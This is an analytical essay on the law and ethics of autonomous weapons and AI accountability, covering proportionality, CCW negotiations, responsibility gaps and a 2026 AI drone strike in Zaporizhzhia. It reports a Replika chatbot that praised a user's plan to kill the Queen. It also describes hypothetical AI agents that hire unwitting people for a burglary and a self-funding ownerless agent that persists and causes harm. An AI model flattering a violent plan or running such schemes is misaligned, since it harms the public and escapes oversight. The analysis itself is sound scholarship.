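*Proportionality* matters when the drone has correctly found a tank, but the tank is standing beside a farmhouse. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating how many civilians a strike would kill, based on the weapon's precision and blast, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely people are to be inside. The estimate determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be, and that officer weighs the expected deaths against the military advantage. Schmitt thinks a machine could usually make the estimate about as reliably as the existing procedure, but he doubts that programmers will soon be able to make it assess military advantage.

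Schmitt's solution is for people to do the weighing beforehand. They would set a limit on the expected harm to civilians that destroying a tank could justify, and the drone would strike only if its estimate was within that limit. Schmitt wants a very conservative limit, which operators could change as the war went on. The software might also raise it for a tank in a large formation, or adjust it according to whether the tank was heading towards the front.

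Sharkey would say that this leaves the hard part to people. He calls choosing a bomb that kills fifty children in a nearby school instead of two hundred the easy proportionality problem, while the hard one is deciding whether to attack at all. Schmitt could agree, because in his scheme a person has already decided that by choosing *X*.

But the answer can go out of date. At six, a tank near the bridge is a serious threat. If the army blows up the bridge at seven, destroying the tank gains much less, and an *X* that was reasonable at launch may now be far too high. The officer can correct it if the drone is in radio contact. Otherwise, the drone will strike at half past eight based on a judgement made at six.

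Whether that is lawful depends partly on what counts as "the attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which could mean the launch or each separate dive. The officer can make one judgement at six for everything that follows if the launch is the attack, but if each dive is an attack, it is much less clear that anyone has judged it. Three hours over one road can plausibly count as one attack, much like a morning's shelling. That is much less plausible for a drone that patrols a whole province until its batteries wear out.

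*Precautions* are further duties before the launch. Schmitt says the officer may not rely on the armed drone alone if a reconnaissance drone could feasibly help verify the targets. When several targets offer a similar advantage, the army must choose the one whose destruction endangers civilians least. Schmitt's example is cutting power lines instead of bombing electrical substations.

Schmitt considers the duty to choose the least harmful means the key to the controversy. Using an autonomous drone is unlawful if a missile under human control would endanger fewer civilians, work as well and put its operator at no significant risk. When the drone is the less harmful weapon, the same rule counts in its favour. But the officer can't apply the rule without knowing how the two weapons compare, and the army can't know that unless it has tested its drone on roads full of tractors.

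The duty to call off an attack continues after the launch. Software can break off a dive when the camera shows a school bus. But if the tank crews surrender by radio at half past seven, only people at headquarters will know, and the drone's camera will still show tanks. If the officer can't reach the drone, nobody can stop it, so before launching he has to consider what he might learn during those three hours.

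### Schmitt's tool and its user

This example does not make autonomous weapons unlawful as a class, and Schmitt thinks the existing rules are enough. He was replying to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban. He argues that the weapon is a tool, that the law already restricts how people may use it, and that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths by depriving commanders of a more precise option. He also rejects the appeal to the Martens Clause, because treaties and custom have filled most of the gaps it was meant to cover.

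Schmitt points out that human control doesn't guarantee good judgement. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. This is a good reason to give people reliable instruments and training in how to read them. It's weaker evidence that the computers should have made the decision, because data showing that an aircraft is climbing doesn't establish that it is full of passengers.

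Calling a weapon a tool also assumes that its user knows roughly what it will do. The officer doesn't choose the particular vehicle, and if the drone runs on AI, even its makers may find its behaviour hard to predict or explain. The law already forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control, as Schmitt could point out, but each state reviews its own weapons, and a state that wants a particular drone has a motive to call it predictable.

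His argument that a ban would be premature has held up less well than his reading of the law. He wrote in 2013 that no such weapons had gone beyond the design stage. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International refers to growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying them.

### Arkin's "guilt" and Sharkey's thermostat

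Arkin, the roboticist, wanted autonomous robots to do more than comply with the law. Sharkey quotes him as saying he was convinced that they could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of" and be more humane. His evidence included a report from the US Surgeon General's Office, which disturbed him, on the battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq. The report is evidence of how people behave in war, but it doesn't show how well a robot would do in the same place, just as statistics on drunk driving can't show that a particular self-driving car is safe.

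Arkin also proposed a software design. It included a number called guilt, which goes up whenever the system registers an ethical violation, for which it relies on human input. Once the number exceeds a fixed maximum, the robot stops firing:

$$\text{if } V_{\text{guilt}} > \text{Max}_{\text{guilt}}, \text{ then } P_{l\text{-ethical}} = \varnothing.$$

In words, the set of lethal actions that the robot may take becomes empty.

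Sharkey compares this with a thermostat in a hypothetical care home. The owner saved money by turning down the heating until the residents suffered from hypothermia, so a court made him install a thermostat that keeps the rooms warm. The court made a moral decision, but nobody would call the thermostat ethical. Sharkey thinks "guilt" is just as misleading a name for Arkin's number, because guilt requires awareness of one's responsibilities. He suggests "weapons disabler" instead. Arkin also claimed that a robot shows compassion if it strictly follows the laws of war. Sharkey replies that, by that reasoning, his refrigerator is compassionate because it never keeps food from his children.

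Sharkey worries that a minister who hears that a robot feels guilt may believe that it can reason about right and wrong, and send it into a town. Language can mislead in this way without openly comparing robots to people. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said that robots aren't afraid and don't forget their orders, which sounded like praise for a soldier, although Sharkey notes that the same is true of his washing machine.

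The criticism is fair, but Arkin could drop the words and keep a good part of his claim. He could say that an army that sends these robots will kill fewer civilians unlawfully than one that sends soldiers. This claim is testable and attributes nothing to the robot. Sharkey answered in 2012 that Arkin's software relied on other systems to tell a wounded soldier from a baby, and nobody had built those systems yet. Programmers also had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the protocol defines civilians as people who aren't combatants.

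Computer vision has improved enormously since then, and machines can now learn categories that nobody has defined for them. That weakens Sharkey's technical objections but doesn't prove Arkin right. Proving that would require comparing how many civilians robots and soldiers kill in similar fighting. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison even now because, as Anews notes, public information often doesn't show how much humans were involved in a given attack.

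### Eggert's argument about permission

Even a robot that followed the laws of war perfectly might kill people whom nobody should kill. In *Handle With Care* (2022), Eggert argues that this makes the law the wrong test for autonomous weapons. One can set out her argument in four steps:

1. The laws of war permit soldiers on both sides to kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.
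2. What justifies this permission is the situation of human soldiers, who may be frightened, deceived or under duress and can't tell which of their enemies are innocent.
3. Robots are never in this situation, and they can be neither innocent nor culpable.
4. Therefore the permission doesn't extend to killing by robots.

Eggert's example for the first step is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A Russian soldier acts lawfully when he kills someone defending Ukraine, and even when he kills civilians, as long as he doesn't intend their deaths and they aren't excessive in relation to the military advantage. Eggert thinks this is morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal, but she accepts that the law should permit it. Some Russian soldiers believed they were liberating Ukrainians from fascists, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people from defending their own lives.

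This resembles Lin's argument that a standard based on a human capacity doesn't apply to a machine without that capacity. In both arguments, a rule made for humans doesn't carry over to machines, but the two rules are of opposite kinds.

| | Lin | Eggert |
|---|---|---|
| Human rule | A demand for respect | A permission to kill lawful targets |
| What the rule rests on | The capacity for moral concern | Fear, duress and ignorance in battle |
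| Result for robots | The demand lapses | The permission lapses |
| Effect on the debate | Removes one objection to the weapons | Adds one |

The two arguments are compatible. Even if it is a category mistake to accuse a robot of contempt, it could still be wrong to let the robot kill everyone a frightened conscript may lawfully kill.

But for both arguments, it matters who is subject to the rule. If the robot is a weapon, it has no more permission to kill than a rifle does. The permission belongs to the officer who uses the robot, a human who may also be frightened or deceived. Eggert anticipates this objection and replies that a law justified for what human combatants do may not be justified for killing that people have automated.

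The strength of this reply depends on which of the soldier's excuses the officer shares. He may be just as wrong as a rifleman about whether the war is just, and using a robot doesn't change that. But he is probably safe and has time to think, while a soldier in a trench has to shoot before someone shoots him, so self-defence and panic are weaker excuses for the officer. They are equally weak for an officer who fires a cruise missile from a distant ship, so Eggert's argument seems to count against a lot of ordinary long-range warfare as well.

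Under the stricter rules Eggert sketches, a robot could attack someone only if he was overwhelmingly likely to have lost his moral right not to be harmed. She admits that separate laws for separate weapons would be almost impossibly impractical and that individual liability is notoriously difficult to judge. Such a rule would also be a problem for the side that is in the right, because a Ukrainian robot would have to spare a Russian conscript whose own government had tricked him, even as he advanced on Kyiv. Two simpler options she mentions are letting autonomous weapons attack only objects and letting them use only non-lethal force against people.

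### Humanlike words and humanlike bodies

Diplomats in Geneva have also worried about personification. Karolina Zawieska, from the Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements, discussed it there in 2015, on the same panel as Lin, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers. Mamak and Kowalczewska recall that people in the CCW discussions often warned against using verbs such as "decide", "think" and "feel" for these weapons. In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that policymakers shouldn't anthropomorphise the technology.

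This is sensible advice for both sides, since it counts against Arkin's talk of compassionate robots as well as the UN secretary-general's talk of "merciless" ones. But diplomats can't give up every human verb, because the usual definitions say that an autonomous weapon "selects" its targets. The word is harmless as long as nobody uses it to suggest that the robot, rather than the officer, is responsible for the result.

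Mamak and Kowalczewska think the diplomats have overlooked the robots' appearance by concentrating on language and software. They argue that military robots shouldn't resemble humans, for two main reasons.

If armies use humanlike robots, soldiers may mistake people for them. A robot can be deadly at close range, so a soldier who sees a two-legged figure in the distance has a reason to fire at once. Shooting a robot only destroys equipment, but if the figure is a farmer, the soldier has killed a civilian, and he may escape punishment because he honestly believed he was shooting at a machine. A soldier who knowingly shot a farmer could claim the same belief. The danger is perhaps greatest for people who surrender, since an enemy who suspects a trick won't want to let a possible robot come close enough to check.

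Soldiers may also grow attached to the robots. In experiments by Nijssen and colleagues, people had to decide whether to sacrifice one individual to save a group from death or serious injury, and some hesitated even when that individual was a robot. A soldier who hesitates to sacrifice a robot, or runs back under fire to rescue one, may get someone killed.

Changing the design would help much more with mistaken identity than with attachment. Soldiers have held funerals for robots that look nothing like people. Sharkey describes a 1990s test of a many-legged machine that cleared mines by stamping on them and lost a leg each time. A colonel watching the test stopped it because he thought it was inhumane. Mamak and Kowalczewska concede that soldiers may become attached to robots of any shape. The experiments with drawings of robots suggest that a human shape may also matter less to people's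 moral judgements than one would expect.

Mamak and Kowalczewska say that an army may in theory disguise a robot as one of its own soldiers, since ruses are lawful in war. Disguising one as a civilian, a medic or a wounded man would be perfidy, which is a war crime. They also want armies to mark humanlike robots with their own symbols. When they wrote in 2023, no army had such robots on the battlefield, though Boston Dynamics had developed its humanoid Atlas for an American military agency.

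### The experts' text of September 2026

For years, states couldn't even agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. When its previous review conference ended in December 2021 without a mandate for negotiations, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report a few days later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript that isn't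 an official record. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that humanitarian law applies. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that the weapons' users comply with the law, and lists measures to reduce risks and secure responsibility.

According to the Red Cross delegate, the report also affirms that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about these weapons to a machine. So even states that disagree about a treaty agree that people keep the duties.

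Several delegations complained about what the final text left out. Brazil complained that it no longer referred to reliability, predictability and traceability, as every earlier version had. Norway regretted that the group had dropped a requirement for people to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland wanted the text to include legal reviews of weapons after modification. 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, citing Deutsche Welle and The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision on human verification of targets.

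These omissions matter for an attack like the one on the road, because an officer who can't predict how the drone will behave can't judge beforehand how many civilians it will endanger. If the drone can change its own target settings at seven, the attack may no longer be the one he judged at six. The existing law arguably implies the missing requirements, since he couldn't carry out his duties without them. But if a state prefers a looser reading, nothing in the text now explicitly contradicts it.

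### The vote and the two-year mandate

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Nine states abstained, including China. The resolution creates no legal duty to negotiate, but the vote shows how isolated its opponents were.

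The CCW decides by consensus, so that majority couldn't settle the matter. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately held up the agenda by objecting to observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that they wanted a new protocol within a year. In September, Austria had argued that another round of talks wouldn't resolve questions still open after ten years. Panama had suggested that the experts meet for at most five days if they were only going to repeat themselves.

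Russia's position is close to Schmitt's. Its delegate said in September that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to choose how. He also expected the weapons to make war less harmful, as Arkin did.

The United States was more positive about the experts' work and praised its text on human judgement. It wanted states to spend several more years discussing how the existing rules apply and voluntarily sharing their practice. It opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although nearly 100 countries supported one, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey took a middle position, preferring a political document without the force of a treaty,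 according to The Insider (2026), relaying The Guardian.

The Red Cross wants binding bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. If Schmitt is right that weapons with uncontrollable effects are already unlawful, much of the first ban would spell out an existing rule. The second would be new, because current law allows an army to kill enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon.

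The two-year mandate from the conference on 21 November omits the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will "develop" an instrument ("elaborate" in other reports) and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

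States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Singapore warned in September that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Sharkey found hope in the earlier treaties because, by 2012, there had been little substantial use of either weapon even though the United States, Russia and China hadn't signed. Russia has since used both on a large scale in Ukraine.

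## Who answers when an autonomous system does wrong

The governmental experts who reported in Geneva in September 2026 affirmed that nobody can transfer accountability for decisions about autonomous weapons to a machine. That doesn't settle which people are accountable, or whether someone always is. Suppose the commander at the checkpoint can prove that he tested the robot for weeks and that it never fired at anyone with raised hands, and the engineers can prove that they trained it on thousands of simulated surrenders. If all of them took reasonable care, it may seem that nobody is to blame for the man's death.

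### Control and learning machines

Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, retells his argument, which one can set out like this:

1. Someone is responsible for what a machine does only if he has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody has this kind of control over a machine that learns for itself.
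3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what such a machine does as a result of its learning.

Manufacturers have traditionally been held responsible for defects in their products. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for learning machines, so society must either ban them or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what they do.

Losing control of an autonomous system excuses someone for what it does only if they had no fair chance to avoid losing control. People blame a man who lets an untrained fighting dog loose in a playground precisely because he can't control what it does next, and he did control whether the dog was there.

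Prediction is also a matter of degree. The care robot's makers could have predicted that a machine which learns when to withhold medicine will sometimes do so wrongly, though not that it would refuse this woman her tablets on this night. They could have made it call a nurse whenever it withheld medicine. So Matthias's argument establishes a gap only for harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen even as a type. Such harms may exist, but they are much rarer than surprising behaviour by machines.

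### Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. He concluded that we could not justly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible.

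Sparrow thought that if the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, the army took on the responsibility by using it. If the aircraft is really autonomous, its choices also go beyond anything the programmers wrote. Blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Programmers who design an autonomous aircraft to kill people and sell it to an army are more like a breeder who sells attack dogs than like parents. We would want to know how the breeder trained the dogs and what he told the buyer. A vague warning that "errors may occur" shouldn't move much responsibility to the army, because an officer can't act on it. Programmers who never tested how the aircraft responds to surrendering soldiers would be at fault however autonomous it was.

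Sparrow accepted that officers can be responsible for weapons that sometimes miss. But he worried that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less its commander's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame the commander. An officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't determine where each shell lands either, but he knows roughly how far they scatter and accepts that risk. An officer who uses an autonomous aircraft accepts risk in the same way if he knows how often it makes mistakes. Otherwise, he is risking other people's lives without knowing how great the risk is.

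This doesn't cover every officer. One may have had good evidence that the risk was tiny, and the evidence may have been wrong. The deaths may then simply be an accident, as they can be when a well-maintained aircraft crashes. Another may have been a lieutenant with a direct order and no access to the test results, in which case the blame probably belongs higher up.

Sparrow ruled out holding the machine responsible because only something that can suffer can be punished, and he couldn't see how a machine could suffer. For machines that feel nothing, this is the soundest of his three eliminations. A machine that could suffer might be punishable, but it would also be a moral patient, and sending it to war might wrong it.

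Sparrow's argument by elimination also needs a complete list of people who might be to blame, but his list leaves out the minister who approved the aircraft, the officials who bought it and the lawyers who reviewed it. And he looks for one person who deserves all the blame, when several people may each deserve some.

### What can be missing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four in 2021. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, list them as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. At the checkpoint they would look roughly like this:

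- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame or punishment for the shot.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain to the soldier's sister, or to themselves, why it happened and what part they played.
- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain it to a court or a parliamentary inquiry.
- **Active responsibility:** before the shot, nobody saw it as their job to prevent it.

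An army can have one of these gaps without the others. Engineers may find out exactly why the robot fired and explain it to the sister, even though no one was at fault. Or the commander may clearly be at fault, but the robot's software is so opaque that no official can tell the inquiry what happened.

The gap in active responsibility deserves the most attention because an army can close it before anyone is killed. It can assign a named officer to check how the robot responds to surrender, and give him the time and authority to keep it from being deployed. If he then neglects the job, it will be clear who is to blame.

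In 2016, Danaher described a further problem, the "retribution gap". When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want to punish whoever did it. A robot isn't a fitting target, and its makers and users may not be guilty enough to deserve the punishment people want. Danaher feared that people would look for scapegoats. His fear fits the survey in which people wanted to punish machines even though they doubted it would work.

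A wish to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves it. Villagers in early modern Europe sometimes wanted someone punished for a hailstorm, and they accused innocent people of witchcraft. If somebody did wrong at the checkpoint, the problem is to identify that person. Otherwise nobody deserves punishment, and people will have to live with their desire for it.

### Paying without blame

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps matter much. These "deflationists", among whom Tibebu and Shemtaga mention Peter Königs, think that existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty remains. There is a lot to be said for this view, since some compensation schemes work because they don't try to blame anyone. In many countries the keeper of a dangerous animal has to pay for the harm it does, however careful he was, and several governments compensate people injured by a vaccine without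 asking whose fault it was.

Compensation schemes work less well in war. They give an army a reason to improve its robots only if the payments are large enough to matter to it. An army that kills an enemy soldier unlawfully rarely pays his family anything, and a rich army could treat such payments as a running cost.

Lin suggested that the law could simply assign a responsible party, though he conceded that this might be unfair to that party. How unfair depends on what the law makes the party do. Requiring a company to pay for every unlawful shot by its robots is hard on the company, but it knows the rule beforehand, profits from the sales and can buy insurance. Imprisoning a lieutenant for a shot he couldn't have prevented is unjust, even if he signed a form accepting the role. The law can make someone owe money by assigning him responsibility, but that doesn't make him guilty, so Lin's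 suggestion could secure compensation, and perhaps an explanation, but not justified punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

If the law does hold someone responsible, it may well be the wrong person. After accidents with automated systems, the human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and its makers.

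In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was sitting behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

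Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, and she was the only one held criminally responsible. But Uber had made her attention its last safeguard, even though it is well known that people can't watch a machine attentively for hours when it almost never needs them.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) sees the same danger for people who supervise drone swarms. Unless an organisation ties accountability to explicit roles, he argues, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest to the system. Operators can also remain formally responsible after losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it, since oversight rules reach them as dashboard prompts that they have to confirm. This is a serious problem for the demand that a human approve every strike. Asaro's badly trained operator, who confirms one target after another, adds little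 judgement to a strike, but the army can still blame him for it.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported two dead and nine injured that day. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that an operator had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. An AI system on board was then supposed to pick the exact target, probably the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to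 get round a nearby building. If this account is right, the AI chose the tanks but the drone hit something else.

Most of the evidence for autonomy comes from one side in the war. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that the missing antennas alone wouldn't prove much, since a drone could be following a preset route. The stronger evidence is a small Nvidia computer, which Ukrainian experts could read because it wasn't encrypted. They say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

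Reporters photographed such computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it made them. However, the newspaper's article doesn't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Meduza's summary mentions no independent check of the code. Autonomous Molniyas also seem to vary, as Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that one recovered drone carried a different board. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

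Rzeczpospolita reports two Ukrainians' very different descriptions of the technology. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, the city's air defence commander, said that machines are now making the decision to strike, and compared the future to the film *Terminator*. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert, called the system a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both could be describing the same software. Kushnikov's description is more useful for finding out who should answer for the deaths, because it draws attention to the people who trained the tool and sent it to a petrol station.

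This drone was apparently looking for tanks, so the earlier claim that no fully autonomous weapon was known to have been used against human targets may also still be literally true, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might not have covered the drone.

### What each legal route requires

A prosecutor or a bereaved family could try at least four routes. None of them involves charging the drone.

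| Route | What someone has to prove | Main obstacle in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Individual war crime | A person intentionally directed an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or knew that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive | Finding out who programmed the flight and what they knew |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime; their commander had effective control, knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it | Connecting the crime to a particular commander |
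| State responsibility | The state's forces broke an international obligation | Making Russia pay |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | The computer seems to have worked |

If the Ukrainian account is correct, the AI makes little difference to individual guilt, because a human chose the petrol station. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. Russia could argue that this one supplied the army, but a prosecutor could then ask what the operator expected to happen to the customers when several tanks of propane exploded. The charge of directing an attack at civilians doesn't require the weapon to hit its target, so missing the tanks isn't a defence.

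Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region kills two adults* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed 37 petrol stations belonging to one Ukrainian energy group, Naftogaz, in the first seven months of 2026. So many strikes suggest that people had chosen petrol stations as a type of target, though they don't prove what this drone's operator intended.

If an operator had sent the drone to look for military trucks and it had attacked a petrol station instead, he would be much harder to convict. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so he would have to have meant the drone to attack the station, or known that it would in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness about bad software probably wouldn't be enough. This gap in the criminal law exists because of how states wrote the law, and they could narrow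 it by making it a crime to deploy such weapons recklessly.

Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, told Novyny.LIVE (2026) in October that Russian drones can now follow a railway line until they find a train, or search for warehouses and gatherings of people and vehicles. He said that Molniya drones with this kind of technology were attacking the Zaporizhzhia front dozens of times a day. An operator who launches such a drone knows far less about what it will hit than one who enters the coordinates of a fixed target such as a petrol station.

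*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes that their subordinates commit. A robot can't commit a crime, so it can't be a subordinate in this sense. The checkpoint commander therefore isn't guilty as the robot's superior, though he may be guilty for his own decision to post it there.

Command responsibility applies in Zaporizhzhia only because there were human subordinates. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the area since May. A general who read reports of burning petrol stations and let the tests continue should at least have known what his staff were doing. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid. The warrants are not convictions, but they show that a prosecutor can pursue a case over a campaign of attacks without first identifying everyone who launched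 a missile.

*State responsibility* is the route that autonomy affects least. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. The family need only show that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack was unlawful, not what anyone intended or whether software picked out the tanks. The obstacle is enforcement. Since April 2024 people have been able to submit claims for damage in Ukraine to a register under the Council of Europe, but the register doesn't pay them.

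*Product liability* is much less promising. Claimants usually don't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The drone's most obvious defect is that it missed its target. The general-purpose computer inside it isn't defective because someone put it in a weapon, any more than a kitchen knife would be. Nvidia says that it doesn't sell these modules in Russia and can't track them after they reach resellers. A reseller who broke export restrictions may be guilty of an offence, but not of selling a faulty computer.

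Product liability fits the nursing home case far better. The woman with the broken hip could argue that a robot that withholds epilepsy tablets without telling anyone is unsafe by design. A 2024 EU directive counts software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect when technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove one. The manufacturer may still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a machine that learns, this defence could reopen part of Matthias's responsibility gap.

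Müller thinks people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how much existing rules such as product liability cover. He also points out that, in practice, a claimant must identify the responsible company, prove what it did, find a court that accepts the case and get the judgment enforced. For the families in Zaporizhzhia, these ordinary difficulties are probably worse than any the AI adds.

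### Agents that involve other people in crimes

Civilian AI systems raise questions about guilt when they influence or hire people. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill the Queen. He had described his plan to Sarai, a companion he had created in the chatbot app Replika, and Sarai had called it "very wise" and told him he could do it. Krook reports that the judge considered this encouragement part of the reason for the crime.

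Krook argues that a human friend who wrote those messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts have accepted even a few approving words as encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime. The law doesn't attribute intentions to a chatbot, and presumably nobody at the company wanted Chail to attack the Queen. Chail himself was guilty and could be punished for the attempt, but it is less clear who, if anyone, should answer for the encouragement.

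Krook's main concern is AI agents that hire people through online platforms. An agent might pay one person to collect a parcel, another to rent a van and a third to photograph a building's entrances, without any of them knowing that they are helping with a burglary. If the agent's user asked for the burglary, he is guilty, because the law has long treated someone who commits a crime through unwitting helpers as the real offender. If he only asked the agent to make money, perhaps nobody intended the crime.

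For such cases, Krook proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent. He would also punish people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, and make developers liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Developer liability is the most attractive part of the proposal, because developers can change how the agent behaves. Strict liability for workers is harder to defend. A courier who earns a few pounds for delivering a parcel knows the least and is the easiest to catch, so the blame could easily fall on him, making him a moral crumple zone.

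### Making the machine answerable

If it is so hard to find the responsible human, the law could make the machine liable instead. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, for the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", a special legal status under which they would be responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

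Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and forbid people to marry them. A legislature can't decide whether a machine is sentient, and a legal person doesn't have to be sentient anyway.

Legal personhood means, roughly, that the law treats something as a holder of rights or duties, so that it can own property, make contracts or be sued. This doesn't require moral capacity. Corporations are the usual example, but a weaker one if, as on List's view, a corporation can judge what is permissible and act on its judgement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer examples. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. If the owners don't appear, the court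 can sell it to pay the claim. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place in the lives of the local Māori people. Nobody thinks that a ship grasps moral reasons, and the law doesn't describe the river as conscious.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and recombine for each purpose. They ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than what the system really is. Their best example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes serious harm. Since there is nobody to sue, they suggest that a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software, as it would arrest a ship.

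This could work for compensation if the agent has money. But ships are easy to arrest because they are large, valuable and in one place at a time, while an agent might have copies in a dozen countries and move its funds in seconds. Leibo and colleagues accept that an agent needs a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, before anyone can hold it to its obligations. But the agents most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to be registered. It may be simpler to forbid people to release ownerless agents, much as the law forbids them to abandon dangerous animals.

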